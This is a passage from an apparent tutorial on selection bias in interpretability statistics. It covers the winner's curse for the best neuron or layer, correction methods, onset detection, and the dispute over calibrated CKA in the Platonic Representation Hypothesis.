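Suppose the best neuron in the sarcasm search has a correlation of 0.39, above the threshold of 0.35, and a corrected p-value of about 0.002. The researcher can claim that this neuron is related to sarcasm. The p-value measures only how often a search would find a correlation at least this high if no neuron were related to sarcasm. It doesn't show that the neuron's true correlation is 0.39 or that the model represents sarcasm in that neuron's layer.

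### The winner's curse

If a neuron's true correlation with sarcasm is 0.3, its measured correlation varies across sets of 200 prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and exceeds 0.35 in about 22% of sets. If the researcher reports the neuron only in those cases, every reported value is too high by chance, and the average is 0.39, almost a third above the true value. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

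| True correlation | Chance of exceeding 0.35 | Average measured value when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 81% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 0.50 |

Neurons with true values of 0.2 and 0.3 have almost the same measured value once they pass the threshold, so a measured value just above the threshold is weak evidence about the true one. Increasing the number of prompts to 800 lowers the threshold to about 0.18, so a neuron at 0.3 passes nearly every time and the inflation disappears.

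Selecting the highest score among several real effects also inflates that score, even without a threshold. If 100 neurons all have a true correlation of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.45.

*Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on choosing treatments from experiments, points out that "winner's curse" can refer to more than one quantity. Suppose the researcher's neuron measures 0.39 and has a true correlation of 0.30, while the best neuron in the model, which she missed, has a true correlation of 0.33. Her estimate is 0.09 above the true value of the neuron she chose, which the paper calls the selected winner's curse, and 0.06 above that of the best neuron, the global winner's curse. The 0.03 difference between the two is regret, the amount she lost by choosing the wrong neuron. Someone who plans to use the chosen neuron should care about the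 selected winner's curse.

### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is to measure the neuron again on prompts that were not used in the search. If there are none, the researcher can try to correct the original estimate. However, *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that if a result is reported only when it passes a significance threshold, no estimator of the effect is right on average for every possible true value.

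For a normal score, the inflation summed over all passing results is proportional to the height of the bell curve at the threshold. A correction that cancels this inflation for every true value would have to be zero everywhere above the threshold and infinitely large at the threshold itself. No such correction exists, because a score has zero probability of landing exactly on the threshold.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey avoid this problem by aiming for an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. *Inference on Winners* (2019) studies a policymaker who runs a trial of several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. When the candidates are independent, their method has three steps.

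1. Hold the runner-up's score fixed. The winner would not have won with a lower score, so its score follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off.
2. The shape of this cut-off curve depends on only one unknown, the winner's true value. Find the true value for which the observed score would be the median.
3. For a 95% confidence interval, find the two true values for which the observed score would be at the 97.5th and the 2.5th percentile.

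If the runner-up in the sarcasm search has a correlation of 0.35, the correction depends heavily on how far ahead the winner is. The arithmetic is the same if 0.35 is instead a threshold that the winner had to pass.

| Winner's measured correlation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | below 0.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the winner leads by a wide margin, it needs no correction, and Andrews and colleagues prove that their estimates and intervals approach the ordinary ones. When the lead is small, their intervals get very wide. For a winner measured at 0.39, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 0.50 and the corrected one from about 0 to 0.50. The corrected intervals have infinite average length, so they compare median lengths.

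Another method, projection, builds intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once and reports the winner's. For the neuron at 0.39, this gives about 0.05 to 0.65. The width doesn't depend on the size of the winner's lead, which helps when the lead is small but makes the interval wider than necessary when the lead is large. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which uses a small part of the 5% error allowance on a projection interval and applies the conditional method within it. In their simulations with 10 and 50 candidates, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the projection interval whatever the true values were.

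The hybrid and projection intervals cover the true value 95% of the time on average over all the candidates that might have won. Only the conditional interval has 95% coverage for each particular winner. If a poor candidate wins by chance, the other two cover its true value less than 95% of the time. The right guarantee depends on whether the reader cares about the researcher's searches in general or about the neuron named in the paper.

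The corrections can be large. Andrews and colleagues applied theirs to an experiment on whether offers to match donations increase charitable giving. The corrected estimate for the best-performing offer was below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval.

### When the assumptions hold

The method assumes a finite list of candidates, jointly normal estimates, and a known covariance matrix, which describes how noisy each estimate is and how much noise each pair shares. It suits a choice among 32 layers much better than a search over 131,072 neurons. The winning neuron in such a search is about five standard deviations from zero, where the normal approximation is least reliable, and the correlations between its errors and those of the other neurons can be estimated only roughly from 200 prompts. The method does not apply to a direction fitted by a probe, because the probe does not choose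 from a finite list.

The winner's accuracy needs less correction when the candidates' errors are strongly correlated. Suppose the best layer's probe classifies 80 of 100 test prompts correctly and the second-best 78, each with a standard error of four percentage points. If their errors were independent, the corrected accuracy of the best layer would be about 76%. However, neighbouring layers make mostly the same errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula puts the cut-off at 60% instead of 78%, and the corrected accuracy stays at 80%. Luck can create only a small difference between two such similar probes, so picking the better one inflates its accuracy very little.

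Recent measurements on language models found that choosing the best layer introduces a small bias. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the accuracy at the peak layer with the accuracy at a layer chosen on other folds of the data. The difference, averaged within each task, was between 0.001 and 0.019. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which uses probes to detect false statements by a model, found a bias of at most 0.010 when it repeated its layer selection inside nested cross-validation. Both studies searched a modest number of layers. The bias is likely to be larger when the test set is small or when probes at different layers make different errors.

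### Shrinkage

Shrinkage uses all the candidates to correct the winner. If the true correlations of the neurons followed a bell curve around zero with variance *τ*², and the measurement noise had variance *σ*², the best estimate of any neuron's true correlation would be

measured correlation × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The researcher can estimate *τ*² by subtracting the variance expected from noise from the variance of the 131,072 measured correlations. If the standard deviation were 0.05 for the true correlations and 0.07 for the noise, she would multiply every correlation by about a third, and 0.39 would become 0.13.

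This is called empirical Bayes, and it removes the winner's curse if the assumed distribution is right. It probably isn't right for sarcasm neurons. If a few neurons have strong correlations and the rest have none, those few hardly affect the overall variance, so *τ*² comes out near zero and the formula shrinks their estimates almost to zero too. A distribution that puts most neurons at exactly zero and allows a few large values would work better, but the answer would then depend on the shape she assumes for those few. Andrews and colleagues tested the normal version in simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, and it reduced but did not eliminate the bias.

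*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) simulates a result that is reported only if it is significant. When the true effect was near zero, the ordinary estimate was extremely biased, and randomised estimators had the smallest errors. These estimators hold back some information from the selection and use it for estimation. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals for candidates that nearly won as well as for the winner, which would suit a researcher whose top five layers are within a point or two of one another.

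### The best layer

Suppose a researcher fits a sarcasm probe to each of 32 layers and scores them all on the same 200 test prompts. Layer 17 does best, with 164 correct, and a maximum test gives it a corrected p-value of 0.001. She writes that the model represents sarcasm in layer 17. But layer 15, with 160 correct, would also have passed, because the test compares each layer with chance. To single out layer 17, she needs to compare it with the other layers.

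Both probes see the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they disagree matter. If there are 12 of these, layer 17 is right on eight and layer 15 on four. Twelve flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. She would need about 1,200 test prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points between two such layers.

The best layer also tends to change when the analysis is repeated. *BLADE* (2026) trains a probe to judge when a language model has reasoned long enough to answer, using activations from four layers selected during training. Ten runs on the same data split selected sets of layers with little overlap, and their layer rankings had a correlation near zero, but the probes' performance barely changed. The paper suggests that the information is spread redundantly across layers, but doesn't claim that the model depends on the selected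 layers in particular.

The winner's location also depends on the statistic used to choose it. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* finds its signal in a band of adjacent layers selected by cross-validated accuracy. Ranking layers by the standardised difference between the groups' averages picks scattered layers instead.

The highest-scoring layer can be among the least reliable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probe directions for moral categories such as care and fairness in each of 16 layers, then refits them on 200 bootstrap resamples of the data. The categories were most separate in layer 0. But in layers 0 to 5, the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.80 with the originals, compared with more than 0.80 in the later layers. The paper therefore advises caution about the peak and bases its main claims on layers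 6 to 15.

Resampling can show this instability, but the results are easy to misread. If layer 17 wins 60% of the resamples, that doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being the best layer, because every resample comes from data in which layer 17 was already ahead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the researchers trained a probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best. A bootstrap that resamples the 100 probes will include the original winner about 63% of the time and usually pick it again, so the interval is far too narrow. The researchers avoided this by adding a little random variation to each resampled probe's scores.

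### A set of layers that cannot be told apart

The researcher can report every layer that might be the best instead of naming just one. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) explains the general principle, which is to test, for each candidate, the hypothesis that it is the best or tied for best, and to keep the candidates for which the test does not reject that hypothesis.

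1. Record which of the 200 test prompts each layer's probe gets right.
2. For layer 1, compute the accuracy of every other layer minus the accuracy of layer 1. Divide each difference by its standard error and keep the largest result.
3. Resample the prompts with replacement many times and recompute these differences. Subtract the original difference from each, so that the resamples show only noise, then divide by the standard errors and record the largest.
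4. Keep layer 1 in the set if its result from step 2 is below the 95th percentile of the maxima from step 3.
5. Repeat for the other 31 layers.

Each layer is compared with the best of the other 31, so the test again uses a maximum statistic. Running 32 tests requires no further correction, because only a layer's own test determines whether the confidence set includes it. If layer 16 is truly the best, the set excludes it only when its test wrongly rejects it, which happens about 5% of the time.

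The researcher might then write that layer 17 scored highest and that the 95% confidence set for the best layer is layers 12 to 21. The set can skip layers, and it shrinks as she adds test prompts. As before, she must fit the probes on prompts outside the test set.

Steps 2 to 4 rely on a normal approximation that fails if two layers almost always give the same answers, because the difference between them then has almost no variance. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) warns that strongly correlated candidates can violate the usual assumptions. Adjacent layers of a language model are strongly correlated. If the probes on two layers disagree on only three prompts, the two-sided p-value is 0.25 even when one probe is right on all three, so it is safer to keep both layers. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) lists alternatives based on sample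 splitting and on confidence intervals for ranks.

Some papers already report a range less formally. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best single layer lies between 64% and 80% of the way through the network in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. This is a modest claim, and results from seven models support it better than results from one model could support a claim that layer 17 is best.

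### The first layer: One Mistake, Three Layers

Researchers also look for a property's onset, the first layer at which it becomes readable. A common rule is to take the first layer where a probe beats a chance threshold and continues to beat it for the next two layers. Requiring three in a row is meant to exclude flukes. With a 5% threshold at each of 48 independent layers, three consecutive flukes would occur somewhere in about 0.5% of searches.

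In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how the dependence between layers affects the rule. They studied Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules that bind to it. After each of its 48 successive blocks, which serve as layers, they fitted a linear probe to identify the residues (the units of the protein chain) that line the binding pocket. They extracted activations for 1,820 proteins and held out 534 of them for evaluation.

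To build the null distribution, they shuffled the pocket labels within each protein, which kept its number of pocket residues the same. They applied the same shuffle at all 48 blocks and refitted the probes. Each of the 100 shuffles produced a curve of chance scores over depth, in which neighbouring blocks were as similar as they are in the real network. A separate shuffle for each block would have made long runs of high chance scores look rarer than they are. The threshold at each block was the fifth highest of its 100 chance scores.

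They then counted how often the rule found an onset in the chance curves, which contained no signal. They tested each curve against thresholds built from the other 99, so that no curve helped set its own threshold. The last column below shows what independent blocks would give.

| Consecutive blocks required | False onsets in chance curves | If blocks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
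| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | about 0.001% |

The ranges cover four groups of proteins. Similarity between blocks leaves fewer separate chances for a fluke, but a fluke that does occur tends to last. Each rate comes from 100 curves and is uncertain by a few percentage points, so the five-block rule is consistent with the intended 5%, but the three-block rule clearly is not.

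Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had chosen five blocks beforehand, using synthetic data with a known onset. They simulated 200 proteins over 65 stages, added a signal from a given stage onwards, and made the noise in adjacent stages either independent or correlated at 0.9. The table shows each rule's estimated onset, with its 95% bootstrap interval in brackets.

| Signal and true onset | Independent noise, three stages | Correlated noise, three stages | Correlated noise, five stages |
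|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, stage 20 | 20 (14–20) | 20 (0–21) | 20 (20–21) |
| Strong, stage 5 | 5 (5–5) | 5 (0–5) | 5 (1–5) |
| Weak, stage 20 | 22 (0–23) | 1 (0–22) | 20 (0–22) |
| None | no onset | no onset | no onset |

With a weak signal and correlated noise, the three-stage rule reported the onset at stage 1, 19 stages too early. An onset also appeared in every bootstrap resample, so only the width of the interval indicated the failure. The five-stage rule gave the correct stage, but its interval was still 22 stages wide, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues treat such an onset as unresolved. The table has one result per setting, so it shows that the error can occur, but not how often.

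On the real protein data, the probes beat the threshold at all 48 blocks in all four groups, so the onset was always the first block and could not distinguish the groups. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues report this instead of changing the rule. They had also specified a second measure in advance, the first block at which a curve reaches 90% of its total improvement over the first block. It ranged from block 14 to block 22 across the groups when the probes used single-residue features, but it has no confidence intervals.

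The study used linear probes on one task in one network, which was not a language model. A deeper network, or one whose layers are more alike, may need a run longer than five layers. To find the right length, a researcher can record the longest run above the threshold in each of her own shuffles and take the 95th percentile of those lengths.

Comparing two onsets is harder still, because a weak signal crosses any threshold later than a strong one, even if both begin at the same layer. If sentiment appears at layer 6 and sarcasm at layer 12, the reason may only be that sarcasm has a weaker signal. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend simulating two signals that differ in strength but not in onset, to see how much delay this alone produces.

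### Clusters in brain recordings

The requirement of several consecutive layers came from brain-imaging research, where the same problem arises across time instead of layers. Researchers who record electrical activity from the scalp compare two conditions at hundreds of time points. In a cluster-based permutation test, they group adjacent points that pass an uncorrected threshold, as in the SnPM example with voxels, and add up the test statistics in each cluster. They then compare each sum with the largest sum from each of many shuffles.

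A cluster's p-value applies to the whole cluster, not to any single point in it. A cluster can begin with a few points of noise that happen to adjoin a real effect. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, therefore object to the common practice of treating the start of a cluster as the start of the effect. According to Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, they simulated an effect with a known start and found that the cluster began too early in more than 20% of runs, and that its start was off by at least 40 milliseconds in more than 10%.

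Rousselet ran a similar simulation to compare six methods, with an effect that truly began at 160 milliseconds.

| Method | Typical error | Share of onsets that were too early |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 5.6% |
| Cluster sum | 34 ms late | 0.3% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 ms late | 32.3% |

The two methods not shown were each typically 40 milliseconds late. All the methods tend to be late because the simulated effect starts small and takes time to cross a threshold. The cluster test did much better here than in the earlier simulation, perhaps because Rousselet used synthetic noise and a single electrode and discarded any cluster that started at time zero. Benjamini–Hochberg has a small typical error, but its variance is 23 times that of the cluster test.

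Rousselet's main objection applies to any method that tests points one at a time, including the maximum test with its strong control. An onset is an absence of effect followed by an effect. If the result is significant at layer 9 but not at layer 8, that doesn't show that layer 8 lacks the information or that the two layers differ. Change-point detection looks for where the curve's average and spread shift, and it had the smallest average error of the six methods. However, Rousselet's version assumes that there is an effect to find.

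Strong control allows a one-sided claim. If layer 9 is the first to pass a maximum test over all 32 layers, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that sarcasm is readable by layer 9, but not whether it was readable earlier. After a cluster test, she can claim less. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends reporting only that the two conditions differ, and advises against claiming a significant cluster in a given area between two given times.

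## A case in dispute: the best-matching layers of two models

Researchers who compare two models often search all pairs of layers and report the highest similarity. The much-discussed claim that AI models represent the world more similarly as they get larger rests partly on such searches. Three research groups have since checked this claim with a permutation test on the maximum. All three accept the test but disagree about whether its results can show that large models match better than small ones.

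### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals converge on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world behind them. One of the paper's reasons is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so the more tasks a model can do, the fewer representations it could have.

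"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Each image was given to a vision model and its caption to a language model, to measure whether items with similar activations in one model also had similar activations in the other. For example, if the two models match and the vision model's activations for a lighthouse are close to those for a harbour, the language model's activations for the two captions should be close as well. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear.

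Huh and colleagues could not know in advance which layers would match, so they scored all pairs of layers, along with a version that joined the layers, and kept the highest score. According to Gröger and colleagues, nobody studying the similarity of representations had yet corrected such a maximum with a permutation test.

### Two measures of similarity

Neighbour overlap measures how often two models place the same items close together. For each image, the researcher finds the ten other images with the closest activations in the vision model. She does the same for its caption in the language model and counts how many items appear in both sets of ten. The score is the shared fraction, averaged over all 1,024 items. If the models are unrelated, each of the ten neighbours in the first model has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being a neighbour in the second, so the expected overlap is 0.0098 for every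 layer of every model.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement.

1. For each model, make a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Each entry is the inner product of the activations for two items, which is large when they point the same way.
2. Centre each table so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Treat the two tables, *K* and *L*, as long lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity: CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖).

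CKA runs from 0 to 1 and depends on all 523,776 pairs of items, including unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap for their main results because the exact similarity of, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. Their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. Their main evidence doesn't depend on CKA, although much of the later dispute is about it.

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA has a chance level that varies a great deal. The diagonal of each table holds every item's similarity to itself, which is positive in both models. Shuffling the captions reorders the language model's table but keeps these entries on the diagonal, so two unrelated models still agree there. In a space with many dimensions, the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest, so any two tables look alike. For pure-noise activations, with *d* neurons per layer and *n* items, the chance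 level is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096.

### The Aristotelian correction

Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons why larger models get higher scores even without a better match. First, larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. Gröger and colleagues prove that width also inflates CKA when two models do share something. With the number of items fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value is. Second, larger models tend to be deeper, so the maximum is taken over more layer pairs.

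Their correction is a permutation test on the maximum over layer pairs, with 200 to 500 shuffles of the captions among the images. The test takes little compute, because each layer's table is computed only once and a shuffle just reorders it. For CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

They then turn the result into a calibrated score:

calibrated score = (*T* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *T* is below τ

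Here *T* is the highest similarity in the real data, and τ is the 95th percentile of the null maxima, with *T* included among them. If *T* is 0.38 and τ is 0.18, the calibrated score is 0.24. A perfect match still scores 1, and any score above 0 means the corrected p-value is at most 0.05.

To check the correction, they built pairs of artificial models out of independent noise, with between 2 and 128 layers each and eight times as many neurons per layer as items. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, even though the models were unrelated, while the calibrated maximum stayed flat. They also tried calibrating each layer pair against its own shuffles and then taking the maximum. This score still rose with the number of layers, because a pair's own shuffles don't account for the search over pairs. The same problem arises when the best of many neurons is compared only with its own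 shuffles.

Gröger and colleagues next repeated the comparison of images and captions with all 204 pairings of 17 vision models and 12 language models. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the score and the language model's rank in capability.

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
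| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that larger models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models didn't agree on distances even among neighbours, since a version of CKA that responds mainly to nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. Comparing video models with language models gave a similar pattern, although only the two larger sizes of video model showed a clear trend in neighbour overlap.

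A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but isn't zero, so the claim that the trend "largely disappears" is slightly too strong. The 204 pairs also include only 12 language models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 204 independent pairs.

### The layer that sets the threshold

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object to the conclusion about CKA. (Dai Shi, the first author, is not the Shi who tested circuits.) They accept the permutation test but argue that calibrating a maximum can remove or reverse a trend when the models' representations have not changed.

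Their argument starts from an exact formula for the average CKA of two layers over all possible shuffles:

chance level = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (*n* − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It equals the number of dimensions if the activations vary equally along all of them, and is much smaller if a few directions dominate. Layers in real models have participation ratios far below their number of neurons, so their chance levels are well below those of pure noise. With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.18 for two layers with participation ratios of 250 and 140, and 0.12 for two layers with ratios of 100 and 140.

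The layers of one model can therefore have quite different chance levels. When the captions are shuffled, the highest score nearly always comes from the layer pair with the highest chance level, so that pair sets τ for the whole search. We saw this with two layers of neurons, where the noisier layer set the threshold for both.

Suppose a language model's early layers have a chance level of 0.18 and no real similarity to a vision model, while one late layer has a chance level of 0.12 and a measured CKA of 0.38. The calibrated score is about 0.24. Now suppose a larger model has the same late layer, but its early layers spread their activations over more dimensions and have a chance level of 0.25. Its highest raw score is still 0.38, but its calibrated score falls to 0.17 because of the early layers, which play no part in the match.

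Something close to this happened in BLOOMZ, a family of language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. For every size but one, the highest chance level was in the first two layers of the language model. But across the eight language models in the first experiment by Shi and colleagues, 112 of the 136 highest scores came from the last tenth of the layers. Between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models, the average highest CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and τ rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184. Subtracting τ leaves about 0.20 for both models, so the increase disappears.

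### How much the number of layer pairs matters

Shi and colleagues also dispute that the number of layer pairs inflates the maximum. If luck across many pairs were the cause, the average shuffled maximum should be well above the average shuffled score of any single pair. Over their 136 pairs of models, the average shuffled maximum was only 0.00006 above the average shuffled score of the layer pair with the highest chance level. The threshold for the maximum was 0.040 higher than the threshold for the layer pair that actually gave the best match.

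Luck adds so little because shuffled CKA scores hardly vary when there are 1,024 items. For debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal and has a chance level of zero, the formula by Shi and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.0014. With 50 items it would be 0.029, and a search over hundreds of layer pairs could produce a sizeable score by luck alone. In the artificial models, every layer had the same width and so the same chance level, so only luck could raise the maximum. The test shows that luck does inflate the maximum, but in trained models with this many items, the differences between layers matter far more.

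### Four families of language models

Shi and colleagues measured CKA between the 17 vision models and four families of language models. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, then averaged these correlations over the vision models to get a trend. A trend of 1 means CKA rose with every increase in size for all 17 vision models, and −1 means it always fell.

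| Family | Sizes | Highest pair, raw | Highest pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated | Each pair calibrated first, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

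Calibrating the maximum removed the trend in BLOOMZ, reversed it in LLaMA-1 and greatly weakened it in OpenLLaMA. The trend barely changed in Pythia, because the raw score rose by 0.024 each time the number of parameters doubled, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. The trend in neighbour overlap changed by 0.06 or less in every family.

The researchers also compared the models at layers fixed in advance, halfway through each network and at the end, which involves no search. The calibrated CKA trend was positive in all eight cases. They conclude that nobody has yet ruled out convergence in overall arrangement.

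Their theory is better at predicting thresholds than trends. For LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia, they accurately forecast the threshold τ from each model's own activations before computing any score that involved these models. But whether calibration removes a trend also depends on how fast the raw score rises, which the theory doesn't predict. For Pythia, they preregistered a prediction that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.034.

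Another failed prediction by Shi and colleagues is more informative. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign when each layer pair was calibrated against its own shuffles before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. If the trend disappears only because the threshold comes from an irrelevant layer, this calibration should restore it. In LLaMA-1, chance levels are highest in the late layers, where the best matches also are. The winning pairs' own thresholds rose with model size, from 0.146 to 0.167.

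The two families therefore need different explanations. In BLOOMZ, the early layers set the threshold, and the trend returns (to 0.89) if the search is limited to the second half of the language model and the average shuffled maximum is subtracted. In LLaMA-1, the same limit leaves the calibrated trend at −0.85, and the raw score seems to have risen mainly because the chance level rose in the layers that matched best. Debiased CKA has the same chance level in every layer, and its results, though exploratory, support this explanation. The trend in its highest score is −0.38 in LLaMA-1, even before calibration, and between 0.38 and 0.90 in the other three families.

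LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, which can be ordered in six ways. Even a perfect trend therefore has a p-value of 1/6, and using more vision models, captions or shuffles cannot lower it. The larger models in these families are also deeper and wider, and the largest LLaMA-1 model had more training text. The reversal from 0.68 to −0.85 is good evidence that calibration can reverse a trend, since it did so in these scores, but it is weak evidence about how language models in general change as they grow.

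The two groups also get different numbers for the same statistic. When Shi and colleagues pooled 187 model pairs as Gröger and colleagues had done, the correlation between CKA and capability fell from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas Gröger and colleagues had found a fall from 0.86 to 0.45. For debiased CKA, Gröger and colleagues found a fall from 0.65 to −0.01, but the reply found almost no change, from 0.37 to 0.36. The sets of models differ (the reply lacks the largest LLaMA-1 model, for example), but Shi and colleagues say they don't know what causes the disagreement. The debiased result is the hardest to reconcile, because the threshold argument can't explain why a trend disappears in a measure whose chance level is zero everywhere.

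### Spanning trees

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local agreement with global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local while CKA is global, but neighbour overlap also ignores distances and uses only which items are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the loss of the CKA trend.

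To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. They calibrated it as Gröger and colleagues did, taking the maximum over layer pairs in every shuffle.

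After calibration, the trees still overlapped, and the overlap generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two models disagreed about the distance involved. The more heavily they penalised disagreement, the weaker the alignment became and the flatter its trend with capability, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, at both small and large scales, but much less on how far apart those things are.

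Each shared link has a weight of e^(−*g*/τ), where *g* is the gap between the logarithms of the two distances and τ is now a tolerance, not a threshold. The weight falls quickly as the tolerance shrinks. If the distances differ by 10%, it is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1 and 0.00007 at a tolerance of 0.01. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, only links of almost identical length count, so every model scores close to zero and some flattening of the trend is unavoidable. The results at intermediate tolerances are more informative.

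Shi and colleagues object that a spanning tree is mostly local. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree. If it were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing the item's other, longer link in that loop would give a shorter tree. These nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree in their language models and about 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model share, so the overlap between trees mostly repeats the overlap between nearest neighbours.

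This objection is sound, but it doesn't show that large-scale structure fails to converge. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, overlapped more than expected by chance in 93% of model pairs at the middle layers and in all of them at the last layers. It is unclear whether this overlap grows with model size. In BLOOMZ, the trend at the last layers was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23. On a smaller set of 1,024 items it was 0.72, which would have been significant without correcting for the number of tests. Model pairs shared only about five to eleven such links on average, so the test had little chance of finding a trend.

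### Any similarity, and more similarity

None of these groups disputes that the permutation test on the maximum is valid. If the calibrated score is above 0, a researcher can say that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other more than would be expected if the models were unrelated. When chance levels differ between layers, the test can still miss a real but weak match in a layer with a low chance level. Standardising the scores, as for neurons in layers with unequal noise, reduces this problem.

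This is a modest claim, because images and their captions are about the same things, and it takes little shared structure to do better than a random pairing. Using another collection of photographs, Shi and colleagues found a median neighbour overlap of 0.043 between vision and language models at their middle layers, with 1,024 items. That is about four times the chance level, but it means that the two models share fewer than one in twenty of their nearest neighbours. With the last layer of the vision models, the overlap was 0.144.

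It is much less clear that calibrated scores can be used to compare models of different sizes. Testing whether a score is too high to be chance requires only a threshold, but comparing sizes uses the distance above the threshold, which depends on the chance levels of every layer in the search. Two language models that match a vision model equally well can therefore have different calibrated scores. Choosing the layer pair on half of the items and scoring it on the other half would not solve this, because it removes the bias from picking the highest score but not the chance level of CKA.

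A fairer comparison uses a measure with the same chance level everywhere, such as neighbour overlap or debiased CKA, or layers that the researcher fixed before seeing any scores. By this standard, the rise in neighbour overlap is the best-supported finding in the dispute. But calibration could hardly have removed the rise, because the chance level is 0.0098 for all models and calibration therefore subtracts nearly the same small amount from every score. The trend's survival after calibration shows that it doesn't come from width or depth, but doesn't rule out other causes.

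One such cause is how researchers prepare the activations. Following Huh and colleagues, the studies of images and captions usually cut off the most extreme activation values before measuring similarity. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the BLOOMZ models, the trend at the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A permutation test does not detect this, because the real and shuffled data are prepared in the same way.

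## Searches that were never counted, and how to report one

Failing to clip extreme activations was enough to reverse a trend in the dispute over layer matching. Every search involves choices like this, and a permutation test repeats only those written into its code. The researcher looking for sarcasm neurons may have tried several prompt styles, read the activations at several tokens, switched metrics, or started with politeness and moved to sarcasm when that gave nothing. Each attempt gave her another chance of a high score, but if she shuffles the labels only in her final script, the null maxima account for none of these attempts.

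### Sixty searches instead of one

Suppose she wrote five separate sets of 200 prompts, scored the neurons with four metrics and recorded activations at three token positions. She has then run 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 searches of 131,072 neurons, or 7,864,320 candidates in all. If the 60 searches were independent, the typical best correlation by chance and the 5% threshold would rise only modestly, from 0.32 to 0.37 and from 0.35 to 0.40 respectively.

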